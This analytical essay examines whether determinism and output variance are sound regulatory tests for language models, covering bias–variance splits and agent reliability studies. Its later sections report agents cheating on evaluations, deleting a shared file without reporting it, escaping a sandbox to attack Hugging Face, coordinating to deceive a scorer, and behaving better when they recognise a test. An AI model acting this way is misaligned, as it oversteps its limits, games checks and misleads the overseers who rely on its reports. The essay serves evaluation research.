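|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Batch-invariant calculations | All | 62% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | All | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Gond and colleagues | LLM-42 | 1 in 11 | 2% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | All | 4% to 17% more time per token |
| Qi and colleagues | BlockLock | Those the operator protects | 0.5% to 0.8% more time |

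The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different models, chips and workloads, and most tested their own systems. The last row compares BlockLock with plain batching in PyTorch, a general programming library, rather than with a specialised server. LLM-42 also did much worse in a rival's test. Xin and colleagues found that its typical response took four to five times as long as Detent's when every request had to be deterministic.

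Even so, an operator who controls the hardware can now make every answer repeatable, bit for bit, by accepting roughly 4% to 17% more time per token. That slowdown is small enough for a hospital or a bank, and probably for most commercial services.

However, Detent guarantees matching outputs only while the model, hardware arrangement and chosen settings stay the same, so an operator who buys new chips may get new answers. Its low overhead also depends on traffic staying similar. In the worst case that Xin and colleagues report, one kind of traffic took more than four times as long to process with settings tuned for another kind as with settings tuned for it. Someone who uses a model through another company's service usually doesn't control the model, hardware, settings or traffic.

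### What a determinism test would certify

Suppose a regulator puts language models in a lighter tier if they give the same output whenever an examiner repeats the same input. The same weights could then land in either tier, depending on when the examiner tests them and how long the answers are. An examiner might get identical answers at night, when the server is nearly idle, but several different versions at noon. If Thinking Machines had stopped each answer about Feynman after 100 tokens, the model would have looked deterministic.

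The regulator would also have to define "the same output". In the test of Qwen3-30B, changing the load altered the text on 60% of the problems but the final answer on only 2.5%. If the regulator compared the texts, the model would fail on most problems because of differences that hardly matter. Comparing meanings instead would require someone to judge which differences matter.

Software with a deterministic mode doesn't settle the question either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang matched in every comparison with one attention routine. With another, it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores calculated while writing a text and scores calculated while reading the same text back. On a different model, Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations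 of program and routine had mismatches in every category. (A mismatch in scores need not change the text.)

Qin and colleagues conclude that passing such tests doesn't establish determinism beyond the cases tested, and they built a system, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof instead. The proof shows that under a fixed configuration, the same prompt and random starting state always produce the same scores. They note that a system can meet this definition and still produce wrong outputs.

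A provider could also pass the test without improving the model, by fixing the seed, storing answers or setting the temperature to zero. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 10,000 prompts. If each prompt arrives once, users will get about 200 harmful answers. If the provider fixes the seed, each prompt has one permanent answer, and about 200 of those answers will be harmful. The failure rate *r*(*x*) was 0.02 for every prompt and is now 1 for about 2% of them and 0 for the rest, but the overall failure probability *p* hasn't changed. The provider could even try many seeds and keep the one that did best on the regulator's prompts, which wouldn't make answers to other prompts any safer.

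Storing answers works in much the same way. The server saves its first answer to each prompt and sends it to everyone who later sends the same prompt. If that answer is harmful, 10,000 people may receive it instead of about 200.

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) changes the error rate, sometimes for the worse. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 40% of samples, greedy decoding will always give the right answer, but if it answers wrongly in 60%, greedy decoding will always give the wrong one. A model that is usually right when it is unsure would therefore make fewer errors with greedy decoding. But if a model gets a question wrong in every sample, it will still get it wrong under any of the three methods.

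If the regulator tested the model itself rather than the service to avoid these tricks, every frozen language model would pass, including those that give dangerous advice. Apart from rounding, each one is a fixed function that turns the same text into the same probabilities.

### Rare outputs that greedy tests miss

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) argues that determinism can make safety tests misleading. Many testers use greedy decoding, which shows only one answer to each prompt. If that answer is harmless, the tester records no risk, even though the model may assign some probability to a harmful one.

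Suppose a model answers a question about mixing cleaning products safely in most samples, but in 0.2% of them it recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas. If the greedy answer is safe, a tester who runs the prompt greedily 1,000 times will see the safe answer 1,000 times. With sampling, the chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. Even a tester who samples can easily miss it, because ten samples give only a 2% chance of finding it and a 95% chance takes about 1,500. If a million people ask the question and the service samples its answers, about 2,000 of them will get the dangerous recommendation.

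The arithmetic is right, but the paper's evidence that this happens in practice is weak. For example, it reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6% of attack prompts under greedy decoding and to 32% when an attacker could use any of eight samples. But it says the figures in that table come from simulations, so they illustrate the argument rather than support it. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker with eight tries would usually do better than one with a single try.

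A defender of determinism can reply that the provider could also use greedy decoding when serving the model. Users who typed that prompt would then get the answer the tester saw, and nobody would get the dangerous 0.2% answer. This would remove a real danger and make the test an accurate description of the product. If the dangerous answer were the greedy one, every user who typed the prompt would get it, but the first tester to try the prompt would also see it.

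That reply holds only for the exact prompt. People ask about cleaning products in thousands of ways, and each wording has its own greedy answer. Suppose the dangerous recommendation is the greedy answer for one wording in 500. If 1,000 people each choose a wording independently, the chance that at least one of them gets it is again 86%. The randomness now comes from the users instead of the decoder. Joshi and colleagues note that determinism also helps an attacker, because a wording that works once will work every time.

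The point about rewordings is a good reason to test many of them, but it isn't a reason to prefer sampling, since a sampled service has to handle the same wordings. The argument does show that testers should use the decoding settings that customers will use. A lighter tier for deterministic systems would tempt providers to get certified at temperature zero and then sell a service with a higher temperature and a button for generating another answer. A regulator could prevent this by making the decoding settings part of what it certifies.

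Joshi and colleagues also distinguish producing identical outputs from producing each kind of output in stable proportions. Stable proportions matter more for most safety purposes, because a service's rate of harmful answers can hold steady even when no two answers match.

### Audits, incidents and regression tests

Determinism is still useful to people who check a model's work. Even Joshi and colleagues call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

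In a regression test, developers rerun old prompts after an update to see whether anything has become worse. With ordinary software, a change in load alone altered 790 of Qwen3-30B's 1,319 outputs, so a developer comparing outputs before and after an update would find hundreds of differences that the update didn't cause. If the software is deterministic and the rest of the system is unchanged, every difference comes from the update.

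Auditors can use repeatability to check that a provider ran the model it charged for. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same model, hardware setup and settings can rerun a request and compare the outputs bit for bit. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model, the outputs would soon differ.

For these purposes, a service only has to be replayable, which means that someone can reproduce a particular answer later. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at a temperature of 1, recorded the seeds, and reproduced all 512 exactly in different batches. A chatbot could therefore vary its answers between users and still let an investigator recover any of them. A rule that gave lighter duties only to systems that give every user the same answer would exclude this chatbot, even though it provides the same evidence after an accident.

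Replay works only if the provider prepared for it. Suppose an agent orders the wrong drug for a patient, and the hospital wants to know why. If the agent's model ran in the ordinary fast mode, rerunning the request in deterministic mode may produce a different drug order, because nobody can recreate the batch in which the original request ran. LLM-42 saves money by leaving most requests in the fast mode, so its operator has to decide in advance which ones an investigator might need to replay.

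The hospital would also need a record of what the agent read. Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping the text the system assembled for the model, the documents it retrieved and the results its tools returned. If the patient's file has changed since the accident, rerunning a deterministic model will produce its answer to the new file, not the answer that led to the wrong drug.

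## Whether the errors of capable models are consistent or erratic

When a hospital replays a wrong drug order, it learns what the model did once, but not whether the model makes that mistake every time or only occasionally. If most serious errors by capable models were occasional, output variance would be a better guide to risk than the earlier sections suggest, because the models that varied most would tend to fail most.

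### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a program estimates a dose that should be *t*, and its answer *X* differs a little from run to run around an average of *m*. The error on one run is *X* − *t* = (*m* − *t*) + (*X* − *m*). Squaring this and averaging over many runs gives

average of (*X* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*X* − *m*)²

The cross term disappears because *X* − *m* averages to zero. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the error that repeats, and the second is the variance. The table compares two programs that should both give 2 milligrams.

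| Program | Average dose | Standard deviation | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Total error after averaging nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 mg | 0.1 mg | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| B | 2.1 mg | 0.3 mg | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

Averaging nine independent runs divides the variance by nine but does not change the bias. It removes four-fifths of program B's error and almost none of program A's. A's error cannot fall below 0.09, however many runs are averaged.

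The same split works for pass-or-fail tasks if a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the target is 1. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, its total error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up a fraction *p* of the total error. An agent that passes every task nine times in ten has a total error of 0.10, of which 90% is variance. An agent that always passes nine tasks and always fails a tenth has the same total error, but all of it is bias. If each agent takes a majority vote over five independent runs, the erratic agent's failure rate drops below 1%, while the consistent agent still fails one task in ten.

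In these terms, a provider that fixes the random seed to pass a determinism test turns variance into bias.

### Measuring incoherence in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether extremely capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model's errors never vary and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

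They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs reported faults in software and automatic tests check the repair
- questions about a model's own attitudes to AI safety, both multiple-choice and open-ended
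- an artificial task, for which the team trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

For multiple-choice questions, the main calculation compares probabilities instead of squaring differences:

average cross-entropy error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

Here *f* is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the options on one run, *f̄* is a kind of average of *f* over all runs, and *y* puts all the probability on the right answer. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Squared-error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar patterns.

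The team usually took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, each sample also used a different random set of example questions in the prompt. A deterministic model could therefore still score as incoherent, because the measure mixes output variance with sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

The clearest result is that every model's errors were more incoherent on questions that took it longer to reason about. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were noticeably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions. Since the scores were so close, the agents' failures on long runs must have been spread over more of the tests instead of falling on the same ones each time.

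By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a result of a model's uncertainty than a cause of it, though the experiments don't settle this.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error, though this trend was noisy. The artificial task showed the same pattern more clearly, as larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps. The paper also includes a survey in which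 people judged more intelligent people, animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, but the survey measures only opinions.

The team used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and compared averages of up to 32 answers. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change.

### Industrial accidents and wrong goals

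Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes "cause industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)", but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They point out that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging over several runs can seldom correct it outside a test. For example, if an agent deletes a customer database, its owner cannot average that run with eight others in which the agent left the database alone.

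This reading gives some support to heavier duties on variable systems, at least for agents that carry out long tasks unattended. But incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a developer improves a model so that its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance falls from 0.20 to 0.09. Its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, and a regulator who set tiers by incoherence would put the better model in the stricter tier.

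Bias is also a doubtful sign of wrong goals, and variance a doubtful sign of accidents. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is probably just mistaken about the chemistry. A model that hid its mistakes from the user in one run out of ten would show mostly variance, even if it hid them methodically. The calculation compares outcomes across runs, so it doesn't measure whether the actions within a run served a purpose.

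The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion, as Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge. Bias can be measured only on tasks with a right answer, and they believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what developers trained the models to do and what the developers wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, a model that gets better at its training objective gets better at the wrong thing. They worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink, so they think their results make it more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task.

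### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured four dimensions of agents' reliability: consistency, safety, predictability (by which they mean well-judged confidence), and robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

Their score for consistent outcomes, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, uses the same variance as the incoherence measure. Since

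(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25

and 0.25 is the largest variance that a pass-or-fail task can have, the score is 1 minus the variance as a fraction of its maximum. The table shows both measures for an agent with the same success rate on every task.

| Success rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
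| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The agent that always fails gets the best possible value on both measures, while the one that succeeds 99 times in 100 is highly consistent by one measure and almost wholly incoherent by the other. Neither measure could therefore replace total error.

Rabanser and colleagues combine the consistency score with the consistency of an agent's actions and costs, then average the result with robustness and predictability. They never propose using the consistency score alone, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

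They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. With only five runs, agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent that passes half the time should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2. For an agent that passes nine times in ten, the expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64.

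Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could do a task often failed to do it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

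The newest models became safer than older ones without becoming much more consistent. They broke the customer-service rules markedly less often, and most of the remaining violations did little or moderate harm. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This suggests that variance did not drive most violations, since safety and consistency would then be expected to improve together. The evidence is limited because it covers 26 tasks and another language model judged the violations.

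### How often agents cheat

More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

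An agent's average cheating rate sets an upper limit on how erratic its cheating can be. If an agent cheats in a fraction *c* of its runs of a scenario, and honest work is the target, the total error is *c* and the variance is *c*(1 − *c*), so variance makes up 1 − *c* of the error. If *c* differs between scenarios, variance makes up a smaller share of the overall error than it would if every scenario had the same average rate. The table applies this limit to some of the published rates.

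| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Largest possible share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37% |

Most of the cheating by the two models that cheat most on the list is therefore consistent. Variance could account for nearly all of the cheating by the best models, but their cheating rates alone don't establish this. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs of every scenario, or that it cheats in every run of two scenarios out of 25 and never in the others. In the second case, its developer could reproduce the fault at will, and a customer could avoid using the agent for those two kinds of task.

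The rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest of the five reported rates was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise, and they didn't always admit it when researchers asked.

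A tendency that looks small and random may depend on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

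A safety engineer would recognise this as a systematic failure, with a teammate's cheat as the trigger. A tester who ran the agents separately would measure a low rate and might put it down to chance. Voting would not help much either, because agents that can see one another's work don't make independent errors. (Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model also tended to fail together.)

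Reports from ordinary use can't yet show what share of errors are consistent and what share are erratic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, and rates 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses of AI they come from. Users are also unlikely to repeat a task that caused harm, such as deleting their files, to see whether the agent makes the same error again.

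### Tests that a model can recognise

Apart from those user reports, all these figures describe behaviour in tests. They apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way in both, and a model that can recognise a test may not.

Some agents do seem to respond to being tested. 茄子 reports that the models in the British study sometimes probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. This sustained effort towards the wrong goal doesn't much resemble an industrial accident.

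These cases involve agents that behaved worse because there was a score to win, so they don't show that agents behave worse in ordinary work. Test conditions can exaggerate a risk in other ways. Pan and colleagues note that testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards in cyber evaluations where agents broke out.

The greater worry for a regulator is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of test tasks as tests and never misbehaves on them, but misbehaves on 2% of the tasks it thinks are real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%. If the model thinks all its customers' tasks are real, the rate in use will be 2%, which is 20 times as high. Its consistency score in the tests will still be at least 0.996, and running ten times as many tests will make the 0.1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

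Making the model deterministic would not remove the problem, because a deterministic model can still consistently give safe answers to every input that looks like a test and harmful answers to some that don't. In effect, the move from testing to use is a distribution shift that the model can detect.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from records of real work, and they can compare test results with the rates they see after release. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This stops a model from memorising them, but the model could still detect signs that a scenario is staged.

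### Variance in a general-purpose model

Variance is part of the risk from general-purpose models, particularly when they work for a long time without supervision. Its importance depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works autonomously. The model's variance is the same in both roles, but a person checks its work only when it is an assistant.

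The amount of variance also doesn't show how much harm to expect. Suppose agents built on a model carry out ten million tasks a day and destroy something valuable in one of every 10,000, at random. They would commit 1,000 destructive acts a day, but the model's consistency score for avoiding them would be 0.9996. A chatbot that suggests names for kittens would score 0 if its suggestions pleased the owner exactly half the time, even though a bad suggestion does almost no harm.

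Knowing how the errors divide between random and consistent is more useful for choosing a safeguard. If the destructive acts are random, the developer could require two independent runs to propose the same deletion before an agent carries it out. Both runs would propose it by mistake in about one task out of 100 million, or roughly once every ten days. If the model instead makes the mistake every time on one kind of task, the second run will repeat it, and there will still be 1,000 destructive acts a day.
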